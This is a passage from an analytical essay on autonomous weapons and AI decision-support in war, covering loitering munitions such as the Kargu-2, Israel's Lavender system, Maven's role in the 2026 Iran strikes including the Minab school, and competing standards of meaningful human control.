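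The third type adds software that recognises objects in the camera image. One example is the Kargu-2, made by Turkey's STM, a seven-kilogram quadcopter with a range of 10 kilometres and a flight time of 30 minutes. STM says that the operator carries out every strike, but its earlier advertising mentioned manual and autonomous modes.

| | Who selects the individual target | When a person can abort | If the link fails |
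|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | The munition, within limits set before launch | Not needed or expected after launch in its basic form | The attack can go ahead |
| Harop | The operator, on video | Until shortly before impact, if the link holds | No new target by video; a dive already begun might continue |
| Kargu-2 | The operator, according to STM; possibly the software | While the operator is connected | Disputed |

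A single model can belong to more than one type. The Mini Harpy, for example, can reportedly attack radars without human guidance and use its camera to attack other targets under an operator's control.

All 24 munitions in the catalogue appear to have some automatic navigation, but this does not mean they can choose whom to attack. Makers advertise most of them as needing a person's approval, and a majority have an abort function. At least eight appear to have some form of target recognition. Bode and Watts found references to artificial intelligence for only two, the Kargu-2 and Russia's Lancet-3.

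### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that, a year earlier in the Libyan civil war, forces allied to the government in Tripoli had pursued retreating troops of the rival commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted the troops down, and that these weapons' programming let them attack without a data connection to an operator. News outlets around the world reported this as the first time a machine had hunted people on its own.

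The panel's passage is one paragraph in a report of more than 500 pages, and it supports much less than the headlines claimed. It describes what the weapons could do, but not which mode anyone used. It mentions heavy casualties in the fighting, but does not state that a Kargu-2 killed or injured anybody. "Without requiring data connectivity" could describe a munition that searches for people or one that flies to coordinates an operator has typed in.

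STM denied the story. Its chief executive, Hakan Güleryüz, said the drone could not select a target and attack unless an operator pressed the button. The company's earlier advertising weakens that denial. In 2018 it promoted an "autonomous rotary wing attack drone" that could identify targets in real time. After the UN report, it dropped "autonomous" from the name and stressed the operator. Bode and Watts think STM probably changed only the wording, not the weapon.

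The earlier brochures do not prove autonomous attack either. STM offered a "fire-and-forget" strike in which the operator enters the target coordinates, so a person has chosen the place. There is good evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, and it plausibly had some ability to recognise targets. There is still no proof that it attacked people whom its software had selected by itself.

### Letting the machine finish the attack

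In Ukraine, the operator's role has changed most clearly in the last stage of flight. A small drone can easily lose its radio link as it descends, because hills and buildings block the signal and enemy jammers are often close to the target. Software can guide the drone without the link. The operator marks a vehicle on the video while the picture is still good, and the drone then follows that patch of the image until it hits.

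Manufacturers were selling this capability before the war made it urgent. The American company AeroVironment advertised that its Switchblade would follow a designated target that moved, and the Polish maker of the Warmate offered a "fully autonomous attack mode" against selected targets. The word "autonomous" is misleading, since a person has already selected the target. But if the link fails five seconds before impact, the operator can no longer call off the attack, even if a civilian steps into view. The software may also shift its lock to a similar vehicle nearby.

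Bode and Watts report that by April 2023 the two sides had used at least six types of loitering munition from the catalogue, all described by their makers as operating with human approval. Lieutenant Colonel Yaroslav Honchar said in October 2022 that Ukraine already conducted "fully robotic operations, without human intervention". But about three months later he said of weapons that attack without human approval, "We have not crossed this line yet". Both statements can be true if the robotic operations did not include attacks.

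Statements made in 2025 suggest that machine guidance is being used more widely. On 1 June Ukraine's security service launched drones from trucks inside Russia against bombers on several air bases. It said that operators flew the drones, but that some lost their signal and continued along a planned route under software control. Satellite images confirmed that the raid destroyed aircraft, but they cannot show which drones had lost contact with their operators. The same month, Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and choose targets by itself. Wreckage can support a claim about a drone's computer and camera, but an enemy's description of what the software did in flight is weak evidence. In July the company Auterion announced an order for 33,000 guidance kits for Ukrainian drones, which shows demand for the technology but not how many attacks it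 has completed.

There is therefore good evidence that machines guide weapons to targets a person has picked, but only weak evidence that machines select the targets. Jamming pushes armies towards machine selection, because once a drone has to finish its attack without a link, its designers may also want it to find a new target if the first has gone.

### Time, distance and the people nearby

Bode and Watts worry mainly about the unpredictability of these weapons. An ordinary shell lands within a minute or so, near a point the soldier has chosen. A loitering munition may strike much later, at a place nobody knew at launch. The anti-personnel and anti-armour models in the catalogue can fly for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of five to 50 kilometres. A circle with a radius of 10 kilometres covers 314 square kilometres, while a 50-kilometre radius gives about 7,850.

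A larger search area may contain more objects that the software could mistake for a target. Suppose there is one harmless truck per square kilometre, and the software mistakes one truck in 1,000 for a military vehicle. A search of 10 square kilometres would produce an expected 0.01 false matches, and a search of 300 would produce 0.3. A longer search adds more because new trucks drive in, and the operator's check of the area before launch becomes more outdated with each hour.

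Bode and Watts tend to treat the whole circle within a munition's range as the area at risk, which overstates the problem for most models. Range limits how far a munition can go, but its operator normally picks a much smaller zone to search. If the operator also has to approve the target on live video, the time since launch matters less, because the operator decides just before the strike. An earlier survey of these weapons, by Dan Gettinger and Arthur Holland Michel, suggests that the ability to loiter may even help operators distinguish fighters from civilians better than they could with a mortar or rocket. A mortar crew cannot call back a shell if a civilian appears. The argument from unpredictability is strong for a munition that selects its own target, but much weaker if a person must approve the target first.

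The setting has changed too. Harpy looked for radars, which civilians seldom operate on military frequencies. Since the early 2010s, manufacturers have concentrated on small models that infantry can carry, and they advertise 18 of the 24 for use in towns and other populated areas. Buildings there hide people from the camera and make the scene harder for software to interpret. A tank is a military object wherever it stands, but a person may be a fighter, a civilian, or a fighter trying to surrender. The soldier who has to tell them apart may be using a tablet close to the front line. The maker of the Warmate claims one operator can control ten at once in a coordinated attack.

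Bode and Watts count 14 of the 24 munitions as having "anti-personnel target profiles". This seems to mean that the munition can carry a fragmentation warhead, since their longer report gives the same number for munitions that can. A warhead suited to killing people is a reason for concern in a town, but it does not imply that the software looks for people, because an operator may do all of the searching.

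### Has practice created an unspoken norm?

Bode and Watts use "norm" to mean a shared understanding of what is appropriate, which may hold only within a particular group. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, and many want a rule requiring meaningful human control. Bode and Watts argue that by then armed forces had already been setting their own standard for decades. Each time a military bought a faster system, trained a crew to supervise it and carried on after an accident, it treated a minimal human role as normal. A treaty that defined acceptable control by existing practice would approve the same arrangement that failed in 1988 and 2003.

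It is hard to test this with catalogues, because they record what weapons can do, while a norm concerns what people think is right. Manufacturers may exaggerate autonomy in their brochures to impress buyers or play it down to reassure the public, as STM's changing descriptions suggest. Rules of engagement are mostly secret and change during a war. A list that deliberately includes the systems behind famous disasters also cannot show how common poor control is.

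Reactions to accidents are better evidence, though mixed. The U.S. Air Force's restrictions on Patriot in 2003 suggest that commanders did not consider the shootdowns acceptable. But no military gave up automatic modes, and Bode and Watts are right that none seems to have asked publicly whether to keep adding automation.

The most direct objection is that air defence is a special case. In a 2020 paper, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote that Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to stay within meaningful human control because they operate within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, they target munitions rather than people, and a person can override them. The Campaign wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, so it had little motive to excuse these systems.

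This is persuasive for a ship's gun firing at a missile over open sea, because no one is on board the missile and hesitation could kill the ship's crew. The third reason is the weakest, since an override is of little use in six seconds. The first two could justify the weapon without it, but they stop applying when the surroundings change. In 2003, Patriot was also aiming at what its computer had classified as munitions, and it killed three airmen. Russia's state arms exporter advertises an upgraded AK-630 for use against soldiers and firing positions on shore. The exception therefore has to cover a specific use, such as stopping missiles in an area free of aircraft, rather than a model of weapon wherever it is used.

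The speed of missiles is a simpler explanation than a norm for the small role of air defence crews. Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then head of the U.S. Missile Defense Agency, said in 2019 that with such speeds there was "no other answer" than artificial intelligence. If speed is the cause, operators should keep a larger role wherever there is more time, but if a norm is spreading, their role should shrink there as well.

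Loitering munitions allow a rough comparison, and the evidence from them up to 2023 favoured the first explanation. Their operators have minutes or hours to decide, and Bode and Watts themselves call direct human control of targeting a widely accepted principle among manufacturers. STM rewrote its brochures, evidently because it believed that customers or the public would object to a machine that attacked people unsupervised. Jamming is an obvious practical cause of the move to machine guidance since 2023, so the example of Phalanx is not needed to explain it.

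The two researchers answer that the principle can survive in words while human control weakens. An operator may still approve each target, but do so under fire, on a small screen, at the software's suggestion. Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, called weapons without a human in the loop "a logical and inevitable next step" in January 2023, which suggests how quickly the principle could be abandoned under pressure. But his reasons were military, and one cannot tell from the catalogues how carefully operators check a target before approving it. Better evidence would have to come from targeting where no missile is approaching and no jammer is cutting the link, so that a hurried approval is the commander's choice.

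## Reports from wars in which software proposes targets

The wars in Gaza and Iran offer some evidence of that kind. Software there proposed people, buildings and vehicles to attack, often hours or days ahead, and an officer who doubted a proposal could usually set it aside without losing a ship or a city. The pressure came from the number of proposals and the pace commanders wanted. Unlike a Patriot crew, which may have a minute to judge one track, a targeting officer may have a whole shift but hundreds of files to clear.

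Moving targets, unlike buildings, can bring back the short deadline. The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) quotes Thomas Withington, an analyst at the British defence institute RUSI, on how AI follows a person through the signals from their phone. This used to be very slow work for eavesdropping agencies. A commander who wants to kill that person may get only one brief chance.

*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* distinguishes three uses of decision-support systems. Descriptive software gathers and presents data from separate databases and sensors. Predictive software looks for patterns and estimates, for example, how likely a man is to belong to an armed group. Prescriptive software recommends a course of action. Users of descriptive software have to check whether the data are complete and current, while users of predictive software have to check whether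 the pattern fits the person in question.

### From a file to an approved strike

The press account *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how a fixed site becomes an American target. So does The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report.

Analysts first study satellite images, radar data and reports from informants, and conclude that a compound is, for example, a naval base. Because they see the raw evidence, they are in the best position to notice signs that they are wrong, such as a playground. They then record the site in a database. The main American one, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Many of the people who later handle the target see the analysts' conclusion but not the images behind it.

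U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of such targets, and military lawyers examine it. If the file showed that a target was a school, they would remove it. The Pentagon also keeps no-strike lists of protected places such as hospitals and schools. Commanders can order target vetting, an optional further step in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence.

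The data feeds then go into the Maven Smart System, planning software made by the American company Palantir, which combines them in one program. It can suggest targets, rank them and recommend munitions, and Albergotti writes that it condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. In the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers look at the target again. If something seems odd, they can have computer vision software compare old and new satellite images. A commander then approves the strike.

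An operator is in the loop throughout this process, but several of the checks may rest on the same database entry. Suppose three reviewers would each catch half of all wrong entries. One wrong entry in eight would get past all three if they worked from separate evidence, but half would if they all read the same outdated file and missed the same errors.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender'* in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew partner Local Call. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the Gaza war and worked with AI that generated targets. They said Lavender scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. A related system, the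 Gospel, proposed buildings to target. Another, "Where's Daddy?", alerted staff when a marked man entered his family home.

According to these officers, the army approved wide use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked several hundred of its names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. After that, officers no longer had to examine the data behind each name. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, because the armed groups had no women members.

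One person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, at 20 seconds each, but would need 18,500 hours, or roughly nine years of work, at half an hour each. The 20-second check could catch a wrongly marked woman but would pass every wrongly marked man, so it gave almost no protection against the errors the officers described, such as marking a police officer, a relative of a fighter, or someone who had been given a fighter's old phone.

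If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. This estimate is rough, since with a sample of 300 the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 14%, or 2,600 to 5,100 people. The error rate would also change whenever the army lowered the score at which it treated someone as a fighter, as the sources said it did. The estimate is of people listed by mistake, not deaths, because the army did not attack everyone whom Lavender marked.

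The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether a person is one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. This reply conflicts with the sources' account of what the software did, but only partly with their account of the review, because officers could have spent 20 seconds on a target even though the directives required an independent examination.

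Evidence from named sources soon weakened the first part of the denial. In April 2024, the Guardian reported on a talk an Israeli colonel had given at Tel Aviv University the year before. He said that during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, his intelligence unit had started from known members of a group and used machine learning to find others like them. He also stressed that people made the decisions. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, had said in 2023 that the army once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine now produced 100 a day.

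A New York Times investigation in December 2024, which drew on military records and more than 100 interviews, supported another of Abraham's findings. At the start of the war, the army allowed officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike, even when the target was a low-ranking fighter. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its conduct remained lawful. People gave this order, which matters when judging the software. Even if the list of fighters had been accurate, using it under this rule with a system that reported when they were at home would still have killed many families.

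In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of May. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 total deaths by then. The military disputed the reported figures. The figures can't be used to calculate Lavender's error rate, because they cover every kind of attack and leave out fighters whom nobody had identified. The evidence for the 20-second review is still the testimony of a few anonymous officers, and no public record gives the average review time or the share of names that reviewers rejected.

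### What Maven did in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), a Newsweek analysis, reports that with help from Maven they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. According to senior officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons.

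None of this establishes how many of the targets the software found. Maven contained Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, and The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role, in which Claude scanned and summarised documents. He also writes that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas it had compiled its list of fixed sites over decades. The two accounts are compatible if "suggested" means that the software picked and ranked sites already on the list. In that case, it mainly affected the order and speed of the first day's attacks.

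Steven Feldstein, a former U.S. official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window in which to review targets and that he expected mistakes. But the pace of the strikes alone does not show how much time operators had for review, because staff could have examined a fixed site months earlier. The Pentagon has not published the share of the first 1,000 targets that someone had recently verified, which would be needed to test his claim.

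Grok was used as well as Anthropic's language model. Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*, reports that the government, defending a data centre of Elon Musk's in court, said it had used his company's AI to enable strikes on Iran. A model that summarises intelligence can introduce a kind of error that a radar display cannot. It may leave out a crucial detail, such as the date of a photograph, while summarising everything else fluently and accurately. To notice the omission, the reader would have to open the original documents, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary. No public evidence shows that this happened with any target in Iran.

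### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Airwars, a British group that investigates civilian deaths, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Airwars thinks the total could be as high as 168.

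The school shared a walled compound with a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been part of the base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence had separated the two by 2016. The school also had a website that anyone could have found, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. American planners nevertheless treated the building as part of the base. Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated information, according to Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

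In 2019, at least one American analyst noticed that the building had changed and flagged this in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting the entry. A U.S. official told the Associated Press that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school.

The no-strike list might have caught the error, but it was out of date too. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief in the Pentagon's office for protecting civilians, said this was well known when he worked there, and that work on the list stopped after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff.

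Three sources told CNN that, shortly before the war, senior commanders had bypassed warnings that the intelligence on Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to have targets ready, as Cohen recounts in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

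| Point at which someone could have stopped the strike | What the press reports | Part played by software |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the entry | An analyst's note of 2019 never reached the target database | Two systems had no link |
| No-strike list | The list was out of date and its upkeep had stopped | None known |
| Optional vetting | Unclear whether Central Command ordered it | None known |
| Warnings about old data | Senior commanders bypassed them | The platform gave the warnings |
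| Last review before the strike | Unclear whether anyone asked for an image comparison | A tool for the comparison existed |

Different people were responsible for the wrong entry and for the failure to question it. The first fault built up over years. People failed to pass on a correct observation, and the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs MIDB, is years late in replacing the database with a more automated system. An officer who opened the file in February 2026 could not see the note and had no particular reason to doubt this building.

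The second fault did not require anyone to know about the school. If CNN's sources are right, commanders knew that the whole list was old and could have had the entries checked again, or at least those for buildings near homes. The software gave a correct warning and people overrode it, which is a form of under-trust and close to the opposite of automation bias. They may have had a reason to discount the warning, since one attached to most of a list does little to show which entries are wrong. But the sensible response then was to check a sample, and no account mentions that anyone did.

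Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting was a neglected career that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to do it. A shortage of trained staff would make both faults more likely, with or without AI.

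### Denials and an unpublished inquiry

O'Connor writes that press reports citing U.S. officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Several news organisations give detailed support for the first two causes, but the claim about AI is much vaguer. O'Connor does not specify which output people relied on or what they would have done without it, and Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame human analysts instead. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* observes that people blame AI even when nobody has evidence that it was involved.

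Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). That is consistent with press reports about the database, but it is a narrow defence, because a planning tool can work as designed and still deliver a wrong entry to a commander faster than before. The lack of evidence also means less while the Pentagon withholds its findings.

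Anthropic was in an open dispute with the government when the war began. President Donald Trump had told agencies and military contractors to stop doing business with the company, as Angelo (2026) notes in *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, The Next Web reported. It is plausible that he did not know, since a supplier may not see how an army uses its model on classified networks, but his statement therefore cannot rule out that Claude played a role. Nor does having a human make the final decision show how well that person can judge the strike. Bode and Watts had earlier argued that complexity and speed weaken an operator's control, and Bode (2025) extends that argument to AI decision support in *Emerging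 Norms around Military Applications of AI*.

The Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a first version in April. On 19 May the head of Central Command told Congress that the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Lawmakers were still demanding the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The Pentagon had not released them by late November. After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and explained what had happened in less than a month.

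A second source of evidence is also missing. After a notable strike, analysts normally assess the damage in three stages. The first two confirmed within a week that the United States had hit the school. The third, a full review of the images and other intelligence, had not begun by early July. One official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace this stage, while another source said the two could have run at the same time. According to Cohen, the delay also had political reasons, because a similar review in 2025 had contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, and the head of the agency that wrote it later lost his job.

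### The case for using the software

Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made the mistake at Minab. A program could have searched the web for every address on the target list, compared new satellite images with old ones and found the school. Some targeting experts want automated checks against public services such as Google Maps, with a person examining whatever the checks flag.

An example with invented figures illustrates the case for this proposal. Suppose ten entries in a list of 1,000 are wrong, and the program flags 90% of the wrong entries and 5% of the right ones. It would raise about 59 flags, nine of them correct, and miss one wrong entry. If each flag took two hours to investigate, the staff would need about 118 hours, compared with 2,000 hours to investigate the whole list. Real performance could be worse where an enemy hides its bases or civilians have no internet,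 but even a mediocre check of this kind would cost little compared with the missiles.

Linked databases would also let staff correct an error once for everyone, so that a note like the one from 2019 would reach every planner. But they can spread mistakes in the same way. Feldstein warns that when software does so much of the work of combining intelligence, a design flaw can have outsized effects.

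Officers who use Maven say it saves them a lot of time. For *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024), the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson visited the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which had helped to develop the system. A targeting sergeant told her that he could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. According to the corps, its soldiers at that time recognised tanks correctly in 84% of cases and the software in about 60%. Computer vision has improved since, but those soldiers were working faster with software that was worse than they were at recognising tanks.

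Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, studied the same corps for *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024). She reported that about 20 people using Maven could match the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. She compared exercises with a real war, and she compared output, not how often the targets were right. Soldiers who had helped to build the system also had reason to speak well of it. Still, their accounts are more specific than most official statements, and the sergeant's figures can be used to calculate how the time for each decision changed.

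An army can use such savings to check each target more carefully, strike more targets, or employ fewer people. In Iran the number of targets rose. Airwars found that the campaign hit more sites in its opening days than any recent American or Israeli campaign did at its start, including the one in Gaza. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* concludes that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. That advice is sound, but it is of little use to someone whose schedule allows only 45 seconds per target.

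Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools helped leaders "cut through the noise" and make better decisions faster than the enemy could react. He may be right about many strikes. Nobody has published figures that would show whether the tools reduced civilian deaths, such as deaths per strike on comparable targets with and without them. Larry Lewis, who has advised the U.S. government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask suppliers for features to prevent such harm, and so don't get them. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can speed up such errors.

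### What the same staff would have done without it

American forces made a very similar mistake without AI, long before Maven. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a U.S. bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that officers had used a poor method to locate the intended target, a military supply office, that the databases meant to catch such errors still had the embassy at its old address, and that no later review noticed either problem. One intelligence officer had doubts and telephoned colleagues, but the attack went ahead.

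The Belgrade case does not rule out that software contributed to wrongful attacks in Iran. The CIA had proposed only that one target in the campaign, while commanders in 2026 attacked more than 1,000 in a day. If one entry in 1,000 is badly wrong, an army that strikes 50 fixed sites a day will hit a wrong one about every three weeks, and an army that strikes 1,000 will do so daily. By increasing the number of targets attacked, software can cause more wrongful attacks even if it never misidentifies anything and its users do not overtrust it. Whether it did so in Iran depends on how many targets the same staff would have attacked without Maven, which no public source has estimated.

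The comparison is even harder for Gaza. The officers who spoke to Abraham said that their superiors kept demanding more targets. Under that pressure, they might have approved names from a human colleague just as quickly. The Israeli soldiers in Shereshevsky's experiments were, if anything, readier to accept recommendations from a human than from a machine. But human colleagues could hardly have supplied 37,000 names in a few weeks, so the quick reviews may have come from the pressure and the long list from the software.

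Anonymous testimony is good evidence that a practice existed, particularly when several people describe it independently and documents later confirm parts of it. But it is poor evidence of how common the practice was, because people who object to something are more likely to call a journalist. The sources also have an interest in who is blamed. Intelligence staff may prefer to blame commanders for ignoring warnings, former commanders may blame analysts, and a company that sells targeting software benefits if everyone blames an old database. The sources on Minab have conflicting interests but agree that the data were out of date, so that finding is the most secure.

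An army could answer much of the rest from its own records by comparing how many proposed targets its staff rejected, how long they spent on each, and how often later evidence proved them right, both before and after they received the software. In the Minab case, investigators have already interviewed service members involved in the strike. CNN's sources say that Central Command has allowed only a handful of officers to see those interviews, so even commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from them.

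## What human control would require, and whether it is the right demand

Armed forces that use these systems usually promise that people remain in control. The value of that promise depends on what the person must know, how much time they get and what they can still stop. The four standards that dominate the debate would change an operator's job to very different degrees.

### What each standard would change at the console

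Article 36 left "meaningful human control" mostly undefined when it introduced the term. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes defined it further for the group in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). They wanted the technology to be predictable, reliable and transparent, and the user to have accurate information about the weapon and its surroundings. They also wanted people to be able to judge and intervene in time, and someone to be accountable. To meet this standard, a Patriot crew would need not only a button for approving shots but also a display showing why the computer had classified a track as a missile, and time to check that classification.

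Supporters of meaningful human control disagree about what counts as one use of force. If every missile counts separately, automatic fire fails the standard. If the whole time a commander leaves automatic mode on counts as one use, a single well-informed decision could cover several shots. Two governments can therefore both endorse the standard and disagree about whether the same weapon meets it.

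American policy refers to human "judgment" rather than "control". The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department repeats this wording in its public guidance. American diplomats told the UN talks in 2018 that no fixed level of judgement suits every situation. On this view, a captain who checks that the sky is clear and then switches on an automatic gun may have exercised enough judgement, even though nobody approves each burst.

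Even American officers have misread the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that a person had to authorise each engagement at some point. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says he was "simply wrong".

The Department of Defense directive is more specific about equipment. It requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, accurate feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These rules address the kind of confusion that led to the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003, when an officer did not realise that readying a launcher would fire it. But they evidently do not guarantee good displays, since the crew of the Gettysburg got no adequate warning in 2024 that IFF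 was failing.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) divided the problem differently. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), Vincent Boulanin, Neil Davison and colleagues described three ways to keep control:

- Limits on the weapon restrict its targets, its search area and how long it can operate.
- Limits on the environment keep civilians and friendly forces away from it, for example with exclusion zones and warnings.
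- Human-machine interaction covers supervision, training and the means to intervene.

Much of this work happens before an operator sits down. Closing Tehran's airspace before Flight 752 took off, for example, would have limited the operating environment.

Bode and Watts focus on the operator. They propose that operators must understand how the system selects targets, where it tends to fail, and the situation around the target. Operators must also be able to question the system's output and have the power to abort an attack. Of the four standards, this one most directly addresses the failures in the shootdowns, but it is also the hardest to reconcile with very fast weapons.

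| Standard | Main demand | Consequence for automatic fire |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Enough understanding, time and power to decide on each use of force | Disputed, because "use of force" can mean one shot or a whole period |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | A design that lets people exercise suitable judgement | Allowed |
| SIPRI and the ICRC | A suitable mix of limits and supervision | Allowed if tight limits make up for weak supervision |
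| Bode and Watts | Understanding of system and situation, and capacity to question the output | Hard to justify if each shot needs its own check |

### A missile, an aircraft and a building

If a ship's automatic gun has six seconds to stop a missile, its operators can learn the gun's weaknesses months earlier and study the local air traffic that morning. In the six seconds, they can't do much to check whether the alarm is right. An abort button would not help much, because using it well requires them to make that same judgement.

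People have to control this gun by choosing its mode and limiting where, when and at what it may fire. Suppose ten aircraft an hour pass within range and the software would mistake one in 1,000 for a missile. Over a full day in automatic mode, 240 aircraft are exposed and the expected number of wrongful attacks is 0.24. If the captain uses the mode only during a 30-minute alert, five aircraft are exposed and the expected number falls to 0.005. But a missile may arrive outside the alert. A captain can weigh these risks properly in advance, and should have to do so again when the traffic changes or the alert ends.

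When operators have a minute to assess an unidentified aircraft, requiring approval for each attack is realistic, because they have time for a radio call, a second IFF query or a look at whether the aircraft is climbing. The value of that approval depends on whether their equipment gives them an independent source to consult. The Patriot crew in 2003 had about a minute but no such source, so they would have failed Bode and Watts's test even though they formally made the decision.

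A rule that allows automatic fire at missiles but requires approval for aircraft protects only the aircraft that the computer identifies as aircraft, and the computer had labelled the Tornado a missile. A safer rule would not depend on the label. For instance, commanders could forbid automatic fire wherever friendly aircraft are returning to base.

They also need a rule for whether the crew should fire if headquarters does not answer within the minute. Iran's procedure required the operator to hold fire, so soldiers who thought a missile was coming for them were supposed to wait. A crew that faces this choice alone, with seconds left, will probably favour its own survival. Commanders can reduce the pressure by providing a second communications link, or by placing another unit where it can protect the launcher.

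When software nominates a building as a target a day ahead, staff can meet all of the conditions. They can open the original images, order new ones, search for a website showing that the building is a school, and ask an analyst who knows the town. Someone can usually cancel the attack until shortly before the weapon's release, and sometimes later. No incoming missile limits the time for review, so if the review takes only 20 seconds, a commander has decided to attack more targets than the staff can check.

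| | Missile, six seconds | Aircraft, one minute | Building, one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the system | Through earlier training | Through earlier training | Through training and records of past errors |
| Understand the situation | Before switching on the mode | Yes, with a shared air picture | Yes, with recent evidence |
| Question the output | Hardly at all | Briefly, with an independent source | Thoroughly |
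| Abort | Mostly in theory | Often, sometimes even in flight | Usually until release |
| Main point of control | Area, time, target type and mode | Approval of the attack, and the rule for silence | The review, and the number of targets |

A loitering munition can resemble any of these cases. If the video link is reliable, the operator can approve the individual target. If jamming is likely to cut the link, people have to exercise control through the limits they set before launch.

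### Objections to insisting on a person

People sometimes judge worse than machines. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines could one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers, because machines do not fear for their lives and need not distort new information to fit prior expectations. Flight 655 partly supports him, because Aegis had the airliner's altitude right and the crew had it wrong. If an automatic system made fewer wrongful attacks and stopped as many missiles, adding a human with worse judgment would cause more deaths.

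Aegis could give an aircraft's correct altitude but could not tell what type of aircraft it was tracking. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre also argued that a software flaw can cause every battery running the program to make the same mistake, whereas a confused operator makes only one. A low average error rate can hide this danger until unusual conditions arise.

Machine learning makes those conditions harder to anticipate. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that developers train AI systems instead of programming them, so nobody can reliably predict how they will behave in conditions unlike their training. It accepts that military AI has real uses, and its main concern is the spread of autonomous targeting from tightly limited air defence to cities and ground combat. Operators may be unable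 to learn the rules of such software, because it has none that a person could read, so they would need to know how often it fails in fog, in crowds or with damaged sensors.

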